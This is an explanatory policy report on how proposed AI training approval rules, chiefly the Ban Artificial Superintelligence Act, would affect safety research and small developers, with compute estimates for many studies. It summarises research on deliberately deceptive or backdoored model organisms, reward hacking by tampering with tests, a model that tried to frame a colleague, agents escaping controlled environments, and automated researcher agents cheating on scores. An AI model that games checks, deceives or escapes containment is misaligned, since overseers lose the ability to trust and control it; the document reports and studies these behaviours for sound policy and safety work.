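# Exemptions for safety research and small developers when governments must approve AI training runs

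## What a training approval rule covers and who would need an exemption

A training run is a computation that sets or changes the weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Several proposals would create an approval regime, in which a developer needs a public authority's permission before starting a training run or before using the finished model inside its own organisation. Supporters fear that companies will build systems that nobody can control, and they want a public body to examine a project before the model is built or used.

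Safety researchers also train models. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, involves changing models and comparing how they behave before and after. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal computations represent, sometimes train a model only to examine it. A permit requirement broad enough to cover a company's next product may therefore also cover an experiment meant to make that product safer. Small developers complain that applying for a permit may be nearly as much work for a company of ten people as for a company of thousands, regardless of how risky their models are.

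How much relief safety researchers and small developers need depends on when in a model's life the rule requires the government to step in, and on the test that decides which models it covers.

### Before training, before internal use, before release

Medicines and aircraft need approval before release. The maker builds and tests the product, and a regulator judges it before the public gets it. A rule like this for AI would have little effect on most research, because the team trains a model, runs its experiments and publishes a paper without offering the model to anyone. It could affect a team that publishes its weights so that others can check the result, since a regulator may well treat that as a release.

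Requiring approval before training can hold up an experiment from the start, because training is often its first step. Requiring approval before internal use (running a model inside the organisation that built it) lets researchers train a model but not run it until they have approval, and they can learn little from a model they cannot run. Both requirements apply even to work that will never become a product, so a law written with commercial laboratories in mind will also cover university groups unless it exempts them.

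One reason to accept that drawback is that a model can do harm before its developer releases it. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of ten House lawmakers urged their leadership to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing incidents in which autonomous AI agents had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A check at release comes too late for an escape during testing, but a check before internal use comes early enough for some of these cases and lets the authority examine a finished model.

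A check before training is the earliest kind, but the authority has only a plan to review, so it cannot yet test the model for dangerous capabilities. It has to rely on what the developer can state in advance. The amount of computation the run will use is the easiest such fact to state and to verify later.

### How to estimate the size of a run

The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

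**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the individual weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Multiplying by the weight and adding the result to a running sum takes two operations. Working backwards to find how the weight should change takes about four more.

Training a small research model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a very large model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If a law applies from 10^25 FLOP upwards, training the large model takes 3.6 times the threshold, and training the small one takes less than 1/80,000 of it.

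Post-training, the further training of an existing model, is a harder case for legislators. Suppose a research group downloads the weights of that 400-billion-parameter model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens. The group's own run uses 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, only twice as much as training the small model from scratch. The total compute used to train the resulting model, however, is more than 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The group would fall below a threshold that counts only its own run, but a rule that counts all the compute used to train the model would treat the group like a company that had trained the whole model itself.

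The formula's limits matter in borderline cases. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters should be counted. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts and is rewarded for the good ones. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computation that the formula leaves out, and a statute has to settle whether it counts.

### Threshold, exemption and fast-track approval

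Several kinds of relief affect a researcher quite differently, but policy discussions tend to conflate them. The fine-tuning run above can illustrate the differences. Suppose the run is meant to make the model deceptive so that the group can test whether interpretability tools detect the deception. Researchers call a deliberately flawed model like this a model organism.

If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and counts only the compute used in the run itself, the rule doesn't cover the group. The group doesn't have to file anything, seek approval or tell any official about the work. It only has to calculate whether the run stays below the threshold.

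If the threshold counts the whole model, the rule covers the run and the group needs an exemption, which is a provision that frees a run, a purpose or a developer from a rule that would otherwise apply. Someone must then decide whether the exemption applies. The law may allow self-certification, where the group declares that its work is safety research and begins. This is quick, but a group that judges wrongly has broken the law, and a company with no interest in safety can make the same declaration. If an official must confirm the exemption first, the group waits for a decision much as it would for a permit.

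Fast-track approval shortens the procedure for getting permission. The authority might delegate the decision to a university committee, or the law might treat silence after a fixed number of days as consent. The authority can still refuse, and the group still has to apply, so the government learns about the training run, which it would not under a threshold.

Fast-track approval also requires an authority that is able to grant it. During a moratorium, or while a new agency is still hiring, nobody can approve training runs, so work can continue only if it falls below a threshold or within an exemption set by the statute itself. This bears directly on the most prominent approval proposal now before Congress.

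### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would make that ban permanent and place a temporary pause on less extreme systems, followed by a lasting approval regime. The pause and the approval regime would cause most of the problems for research.

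The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill changed between its announcement and its introduction, which may explain why accounts of it differ. The one-page summary released with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, has nearly the same wording on modification. Under the stricter definition in the sponsors' release on introduction, published in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system must exceed human performance across most domains or be able to destroy or disempower humanity. A ban that included systems that only match human performance would apply sooner and cover more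 research models.

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI systems. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the sponsors' detailed summary of the bill, a system counts as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations. Work on such systems would have to stop immediately and could resume only once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had all its staff and clear rules in place, so the pause has no fixed length. A cabinet department needs money, a confirmed secretary and regulations, and a delay in any of these would prolong the pause for everyone training systems at or above the threshold. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives no timetable but reports Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

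Under the reported threshold, training the small model in the example above would be allowed, but the fine-tuning run might not be. The summary, as Stan reports it, applies the threshold to the system, not the training run, and on a natural reading a fine-tuned copy of a very large model is still a system trained on more than 10^25 operations. If the statute works that way, an experiment small enough to run on a laptop would have to stop during the pause if it used a large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download).

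Press accounts disagree most about which steps would need federal approval afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, mentions only approval before deployment, which would make approval a condition of release, not of training. Stan writes that companies would need a charter from the department before building or selling advanced systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes an authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, followed by approval of each model before deployment. Roll Call adds that firms would submit plans to the department before development begins.

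These accounts are compatible if the bill imposes three separate requirements: a charter that licenses the organisation, a plan that describes the project, and a final approval of the finished model. A research group that never deploys anything would need the charter and the plan but not the final approval. It is unclear whether researchers would have to wait for the department to approve the pre-development plan or would only have to file it.

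The charter would also require laboratories to give the secretary of the new department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the largest current scale, can assign staff to provide this access, but a university laboratory that rents its computing from a cloud provider may not be able to grant it.

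Wilkins also reports that the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could change the threshold as the technology changes. Stan's figure of 10^25 operations is most likely the starting value, which would reconcile the two accounts. A movable threshold helps legislators who fear that a fixed number will go out of date, but researchers could not rely on it, because a secretary could extend the rule to small academic models without a vote in Congress. A sympathetic secretary might also use this power to exempt research, but a successor could withdraw the exemption.

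Compute may not be the only test. Roll Call reports that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan's description is milder and treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign to watch for. If Roll Call is right and no compute threshold limits the provision, the ban would severely restrict safety research. It would cover model organisms of deception, which are systems deliberately built to deceive people, even though such a system could have only 1 billion parameters and pose no danger to anyone. A permit system would not help, because regulators could not issue permits for systems that the law bans outright.

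Such a ban is hard to reconcile with the department's own tasks. Sanders and Casar say these include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. Engineers commonly try to remove a capability by training the model further, and they need models that have the capability to test whether a removal method works.

These uncertainties matter because the penalties are severe. Tom's Guide reports fines and up to 20 years in prison for certain company decision-makers and for unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Wilkins also reports ten-year bans on individual employees from the industry. The word "recklessly" should protect a researcher who makes an honest arithmetic mistake, but it offers less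 assurance to one who goes ahead knowing that the status of a fine-tuned model is unclear.

Neither the bill's one-page summary nor the release on its introduction lists an exemption for research or small developers, and Roll Call, Tom's Guide and Wilkins report none. Summaries this short can omit an exemption, so this is weak evidence that the bill has none. The reported penalties are stronger evidence. They include a provision on unaffiliated individuals, which would have little purpose if the sponsors meant to regulate only large companies. This suggests that small size alone would not exempt a developer. Casar said that the pause does not cover all AI, but that limit on the bill's scope protects work on small models, not safety research on large ones.

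Some people in safety work support the bill despite this. The Los Angeles Times names among its supporters Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group. Someone who expects the next generation of models to be dangerous may accept halting some useful experiments in order to halt the rest. However, Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a more measured approach is necessary.

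### Prospects, and the law in the meantime

Tom's Guide reports that the bill is still in committee. When it was introduced, the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The November 2026 elections improved its chances somewhat. Wilkins wrote on 11 November that Democrats would take the majority, that the bill was gaining support, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona had called for a pause on advanced AI as a first-day priority. He added that moderate Democrats had not committed themselves. President Trump, who has resisted federal controls on AI, can still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

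The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it with new numbers and take it through committee again. They could change the text when they do, which would be a natural time to add a research exemption if they want one.

No American developer needs permission to train a model. In a statement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Casar called the technology "less regulated than the average food truck". Some states have laws on frontier models, but these rely on disclosure and audits, and some have revenue tests that spare smaller companies. A California law calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up its implementation. These state laws may not last, because a bipartisan House draft, the Great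 American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override some state laws on AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

At the federal level, ExecutiveGov reports that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary process for frontier developers to share models with the government before public release. Critics call it licensing in effect, and how far that is true depends on whether a large company can decline without suffering for it. Even if the critics are right, the process applies only to models intended for release, so a team that trains a model for an experiment and keeps it in the laboratory has nothing to submit.

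Press reports describe an October 2026 draft bill from the AI company Anthropic under which only a court could suspend a model. According to a headline in Futurism, the magazine that carried Wilkins's article, the company wants shutdowns reserved for models poised to kill more than 50 people, though a critical outlet's headline may not reflect the draft's wording. As described, the draft would require the government to persuade a judge to stop a model, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would require the developer to satisfy a department before building one. Safety researchers and small companies would therefore need no exemption to begin work under Anthropic's draft. However, the government could act only once a model existed and someone had gathered enough evidence for a hearing, and there may not be time for that if a model escapes during a test.

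## What safety research needs to train, and how much compute it takes

Some safety researchers train nothing and only study a finished model as it runs, while others train a model from scratch. Most start from a model that someone else has trained, often with hundreds of thousands of times more compute than their own experiment uses. Working out which projects a compute threshold would cover therefore requires knowing both how much new compute each project uses and how much went into training any base model it starts from.

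### Reading a model that already exists

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, which interpretability researchers record and study. The logit lens feeds activations from a middle layer straight into the model's last step, which turns them into predictions of the next word. This gives a rough idea of what the model would have predicted if it had stopped at that layer. To make a steering vector, a researcher runs the model on pairs of contrasting prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The researcher then adds the difference back in while the model is running to see how its behaviour changes.

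Neither method changes any weights, so a rule on training would not apply to this work, but a rule on internal use would. Running a model takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared 13 sets of tools by giving each to an AI agent to investigate models in which the team had planted a hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts. Steering the model towards honesty lowered that to 22.3%. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of attempts. That tool used a second model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue, and did not examine activations. On the easiest targets, tools that work on the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.

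These results are discouraging for interpretability, but the team could get them only because it knew in advance what was wrong with each model. Someone had to train those flawed models first. An exemption that covered only running a model would therefore protect the use of interpretability tools but not the experiments that show whether they work.

### Training small networks on a model's activations

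A single activation often plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites a list of activations, *x*, as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, in two steps:

**f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)**

**x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec**

The first step computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and the function σ sets most of those strengths to zero. The second step adds up the remaining entries to rebuild the original activations as closely as possible. Training adjusts the weights W and b to make this quantity small:

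**‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f(x))**

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry will then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language, an emotion or an attempt to deceive. This training does not change the language model's own weights.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained and released such networks for five sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The basic set has twelve SAEs for every layer, one for each combination of three places to read from, two dictionary sizes and two levels of sparsity. The team also trained transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input, so that researchers can trace a chain of reasoning from layer to layer. In automated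 scoring, dictionary entries that were active less often tended to be easier to interpret. McDougall and colleagues caution that the field has no agreed measure of how good an SAE is.

Training one SAE takes little compute. If the activation list holds 5,000 numbers and the dictionary has 16,000 entries, the SAE has about 2 × 5,000 × 16,000 = 160 million weights. Training it on activations from 4 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. A dictionary of 1 million entries raises that to 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Running a 27-billion-parameter model over the same tokens to collect the activations takes another 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

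Training a full set of SAEs takes much more compute because there are so many of them. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that training the first Gemma Scope took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and that it saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Google reports training that model on 8 trillion tokens, or about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the SAEs took roughly 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This compute was split across hundreds of very small runs, so a regulator would count the project as large only if it added the runs together.

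### Fine-tuning model organisms

Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 flawed models, or model organisms, from Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter open-weight model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. The team taught each behaviour to some models by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and to others by training them on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the team trained them again not to.

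All of this training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Assuming the invented documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a run on all 40,000 took at most 6 × 70 billion parameters × 40 million tokens, or 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP. This is a slight overestimate, because LoRA skips some of the work for the frozen weights. Even with the second round of training, the 56 models together probably took about 10^21 FLOP. Meta reports training Llama 3.3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the same formula.

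Many experiments in this area are smaller still. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) made models misaligned and then tried to undo the misalignment. Each run took 20 to 75 minutes on one high-end graphics processor (GPU). Such a chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the longest run used less than 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

Researchers usually have to train more model organisms than they end up using. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check on 13 organisms from AuditBench. To pass, an organism had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the control, an ordinary Qwen3-14B model with 14 billion parameters. Only 7 passed. A researcher who had to describe every training run in advance could not have said which runs would produce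 useful organisms.

### Pretraining from scratch to test the effect of data

Fine-tuning a finished model cannot fully answer questions about what it learned from its original training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would be safer if it had never read about dangerous biology. They removed the roughly 8% of pretraining documents that contained two or more terms from a list of warning words, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about risky biology from 43% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. Average scores on general knowledge barely changed.

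The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of biology text. That is more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards lasted. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it in the prompt.

Each model took in about 550 billion tokens, so the estimate for one run is:

**6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP**

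O'Brien and colleagues' own figure is higher, at 3.14 × 10^22 operations. To save memory, they discarded some intermediate results during training and recomputed them when needed, which raised the count from 6 to about 8.3 operations per parameter per token. A law would have to specify whether repeated work counts, but it makes no practical difference here because more than 300 such runs would fit under 10^25 even by the higher count. The team's released models imply four separate rounds of main training and six shorter final stages, which total about 9.5 × 10^22 operations by the standard formula.

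*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used the same model size and about the same amount of text to test whether models learn to behave badly from the many texts they read about AI systems that turn against people. The team added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. Asked to choose between a good and a bad action, the ordinary model picked the bad one 45% of the time, and the model trained on the added documents did so 9% of the time. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after both models went through the same post-training.

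In these questions, a model chooses between two written options, so its answers are limited evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools. Even so, the result suggests an inexpensive intervention that developers could add to their usual training data, and only a pretraining experiment could have tested it properly.

Each run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which would be 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP at the chip's maximum speed. The formula's 2.3 × 10^22 is about a third of this, which is plausible because chips rarely run at full speed. The team saved some compute by reusing O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as its baseline. It also found that adding the documents only in the last 10% of training gave most of the benefit. A follow-up that added them only at that stage would need only about 2 × 10^21 FLOP of new compute, but it would have to start from an existing partly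 trained model.

### Large-scale reinforcement learning

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models better at reasoning and long tasks. This training also creates a safety problem called reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its code.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic situations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They trained a second model on only the usual data, with the same amount of compute. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement disappeared when the team kept the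 new situations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, so the reward seems to have caused it. The first model refused more requests, but it still did better on the questions that both models answered.

An outside group would struggle to repeat this because the team mixed its data into OpenAI's own training material, and 16 of the 53 tests drew on real use of OpenAI's products. The compute is hard to estimate without knowing the model's size and the length of the run.

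A team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has partly reproduced a safety finding from inside an AI company. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this with four open-weight models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on coding problems that a model could solve honestly or pass by cheating. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings. The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the smallest models tried to frame a colleague in 65% of the relevant tests, while other models changed very little.

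Before reinforcement learning began, the team trained the models on about 366 million tokens of invented documents and example conversations. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that takes 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Reinforcement learning then adds roughly 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, two to generate it and six to learn from it. The model would have to produce nearly 40 billion tokens before the run reached 10^22 FLOP, far more than a modest experiment on coding problems would normally involve.

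### AI agents that run the experiments

Alignment researchers have begun to hand whole experiments to AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems to fix, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on tests whose questions the agent could not see. The agent repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours.

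The agents tried 1,601 methods across the ten problems. For each problem, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had not known about. The best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers had worked on. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts.

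Each of the 1,601 attempts used less than 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. Together they used less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about an eighth of the compute for one pretraining run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. An approval regime with no minimum compute threshold would have had to process every attempt.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test much closer to current products. They had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best contained about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on a combined alignment score, against 72% for the released model. If the examples averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass over them would take less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP even for a model with a trillion parameters. But only Anthropic could provide the early version.

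Automation suits some safety problems better than others. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests partly to avoid this. Even on those problems, 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

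### How the projects compare with possible thresholds

The table compares these estimates with four possible thresholds: 10^22, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The estimates for base models come from applying the standard formula to token counts published by Google, Meta and Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo models. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and those for small runs by more, but errors of that size would rarely change which thresholds a project exceeds.

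| Project | New compute, one run | New compute, whole project | Already in the base model | Highest threshold passed by one new run | Highest threshold passed with the base model included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading activations of Llama 3.3 70B (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 6.3 × 10^24 | None | 10^24 |
| First Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | About 10^18 to 10^20 | 6.5 × 10^22 | 4.3 × 10^23 (Gemma 2 9B) | None | 10^22 |
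| AuditBench model organisms (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10^19 | About 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^24 | None | 10^24 |
| Filtering out dangerous biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^22 | 9.5 × 10^22 | None | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Adding documents about well-behaved AI (Tice and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^22 | At least 7 × 10^22 | None for the new full runs | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Reward hacking in Olmo 3 32B (Golechha and colleagues) | 7 × 10^19, plus reinforcement learning | Not estimated | 1.1 × 10^24 | Probably none | 10^24 |
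| Automated researchers, small models (Chen and colleagues) | Under 1.8 × 10^18 | Under 3 × 10^21 | Up to 2.5 × 10^23 (Olmo 3 7B) | None | 10^22 |
| Automated researcher, early Opus 4.8 (Chen and colleagues) | Probably under 2 × 10^19 | Probably under 10^21 | Unknown, probably above 10^25 | None | Probably 10^25 or higher |

If only new compute counts, none of these projects comes near 10^24, even with all its runs added together, and a threshold of 10^22 would cover the two pretraining studies and little else. If the compute used to train the base model also counts, work on Llama 3.3 70B comes close to 10^25, and work on a much larger model trained on as much text would exceed it. The counting method therefore matters more to most safety researchers than the exact threshold.

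### Whether small models are enough

Opponents of training restrictions can argue that safety research needs frontier models, which could mean that researchers need to study one or that they need to train a new one. The projects in the table are good evidence that researchers sometimes need to study a frontier model. There is much less evidence in them that a safety experiment requires training at the largest scale, since even the work on Opus 4.8 took a small run on top of a model that Anthropic had already built.

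Some behaviours appear only in models above a certain size. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes LoRA experiments on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model became broadly misaligned when very few weights were added, but the effect nearly disappeared when more were added. The same experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model did not reproduce this pattern. Researchers with only the smaller model would have missed it, although outside groups can still download and train a 32-billion-parameter model.

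Golechha and colleagues found a similar split in one part of their work. Training on documents about reward hacking, before any reinforcement learning, raised misalignment in the 32-billion and 120-billion-parameter models but made no significant difference in the two smaller ones. But after reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model had the highest misalignment scores. A larger model was therefore not always the better test subject, and nobody can assume that danger grows with size.

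A model also has to have knowledge or a skill before an experiment can remove it. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues made their training runs just long enough for the unfiltered model to answer half the questions on a standard biology test correctly. Research on skills that only stronger models have, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, would need to start with a stronger model.

There is also evidence that findings carry over from small models to larger ones. Chen and colleagues applied methods that their agents had developed on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. The improvements held for all ten problems on the test that the agents had not seen. This is useful evidence for modest increases in size, but little evidence that a method developed on a 2-billion-parameter model would work on one several hundred times larger, so a developer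 who used it there would have to take that on trust.

Results can also differ between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some ways of cheating became more likely to cheat in ways they had not practised, whether or not the prompt asked them to. Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked. A result from one small model may therefore not hold for another of the same size, and testing several families is probably a better use of a limited budget than testing one slightly larger model.

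The evidence supports using small models to develop methods and find likely mechanisms, but not to show that a frontier model is safe. It also supports checking the important results on the largest model available.

### What open-weight models can support

Open-weight models can support a large part of this work. Anyone with suitable hardware can read their activations, train SAEs on them or turn them into model organisms without the cooperation of the companies that built them. Google DeepMind (2025) describes covering Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters as one of the upgrades that make more ambitious safety research possible. Chen and colleagues also ran their agents for a week on an open-weight 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the agents reduced all ten problems together.

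Some safety research needs more than a model's weights. Golechha and colleagues chose the Olmo 3 models because Ai2 has published the training data, the methods and copies of the model from each stage of training. This let them add their documents at the same stage as Anthropic had, without pretraining a model themselves. They still lacked Claude's weights and the details of Anthropic's training, which they describe as a "blocker" for further work on why reward hacking leads to wider misbehaviour. When their results differed from Anthropic's, they could not tell whether the model, the training environment or something else was responsible.

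Open-weight models are least useful for problems that first appear at the frontier. Chen and colleagues point out that such failures have no tests yet, so automated researchers have no way to measure progress on them. Other failures may show up only when an agent works on a task for days, which makes every experiment slow and expensive. Researchers can't study these problems until someone builds a frontier model, and then usually only its developer can change its training.

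Supporters of a pause can accept that loss, because failures that occur only in models nobody has built cannot yet hurt anyone. But once the pause ended, developers would start training a new generation of models. They would have better general methods if research on smaller models had continued, but they would not have seen the failures specific to that generation.

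## How an approval requirement would slow or deter safety research

An approval requirement can hold back safety research in four ways. Researchers have to wait for each decision, and they spend staff time on each application even when the run is tiny. They may abandon a project because they can't tell whether it is legal. They may also have fewer open-weight models to study, since companies that need permission to publish weights will probably publish them less often. There are no American waiting times or application costs to report yet, so the figures below are worked examples.

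### Waiting for a decision on each run

Suppose a team plans twelve training runs of three weeks each. It uses the results of each run to design the next, so it has to do them one at a time. Without review, the project takes 36 weeks. If a regulator takes 30 days to review each run, the reviews add about 51 weeks and the project takes about 87. With a single 30-day review of the whole programme, it would take about 40 weeks.

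The general formula is:

**project time = number of runs × (time per run + share of runs needing review × review time)**

The table gives the length of the project in weeks for different review times.

| Review time | All 12 runs need review | 6 runs | 3 runs | 1 run, or one review of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 37.7 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 36.1 |
| 7 days | 48.0 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 37.0 |
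| 14 days | 60.0 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 38.0 |
| 30 days | 87.4 | 61.7 | 48.9 | 40.3 |
| 90 days | 190.3 | 113.1 | 74.6 | 48.9 |

The delay, as a fraction of the project's original length, is the share of runs needing review times the review time, divided by the time per run. If a 5% delay counts as negligible, a project with three-week runs can absorb a one-day review of every run, a four-day review of every fourth run, or a twelve-day review of one run in twelve.

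The same review time slows research much more when experiments use little compute and their runs are short. A 30-day review adds a third to the time a three-month pretraining run takes, but it lasts 576 times as long as a 75-minute fine-tuning run. In Chen and colleagues' 60-hour experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, reviewing the 50 datasets one after another, at 30 days each, would have taken more than four years.

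A team can recover some of the time by applying early. If it can narrow each next experiment to three candidates and applies for all three while the current run is still going, it waits nine days between runs instead of 30, and the project takes about 54 weeks. However, it has to file 34 applications instead of 12. If every team did this, the regulator would have nearly three times as much to read, and its reviews would probably take longer.

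Reviewing the whole programme once saves far more time, but only if the approval covers runs the team hasn't designed yet. A regulator that requires exact details of every run can't give such approval, because the team doesn't know those details until it has seen the earlier results.

### The cost of each application

If an application takes 20 hours of staff time, twelve applications would take 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's work. A large company can give this work to a compliance department, but in a university group the people who run the experiments would probably have to do it. If each of the 1,601 training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried had needed its own application, the paperwork would have taken about 32,000 hours, or some 16 years of full-time work.

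Adding a fixed amount of work to every experiment also changes which ones people choose. Safety researchers often make many quick attempts, as they do with model organisms, because they can't predict which will succeed. If seeking approval added 20 hours of work to each attempt, a team would make fewer attempts and favour those it already expected to work. It would miss some surprising results as a result, even if the regulator approved everything.

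### Research that nobody dares to start

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act shows how unclear definitions could deter research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its complaint fits the reported ban on systems able to deceive humans, since existing models have deceived people in tests.

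Casar has also said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The Sonnet 5 experiment, in which one Claude model designed training data for a stronger one, nearly fits that description. People chose the goal, but a cautious lawyer could not be sure that this counts as enough human input.

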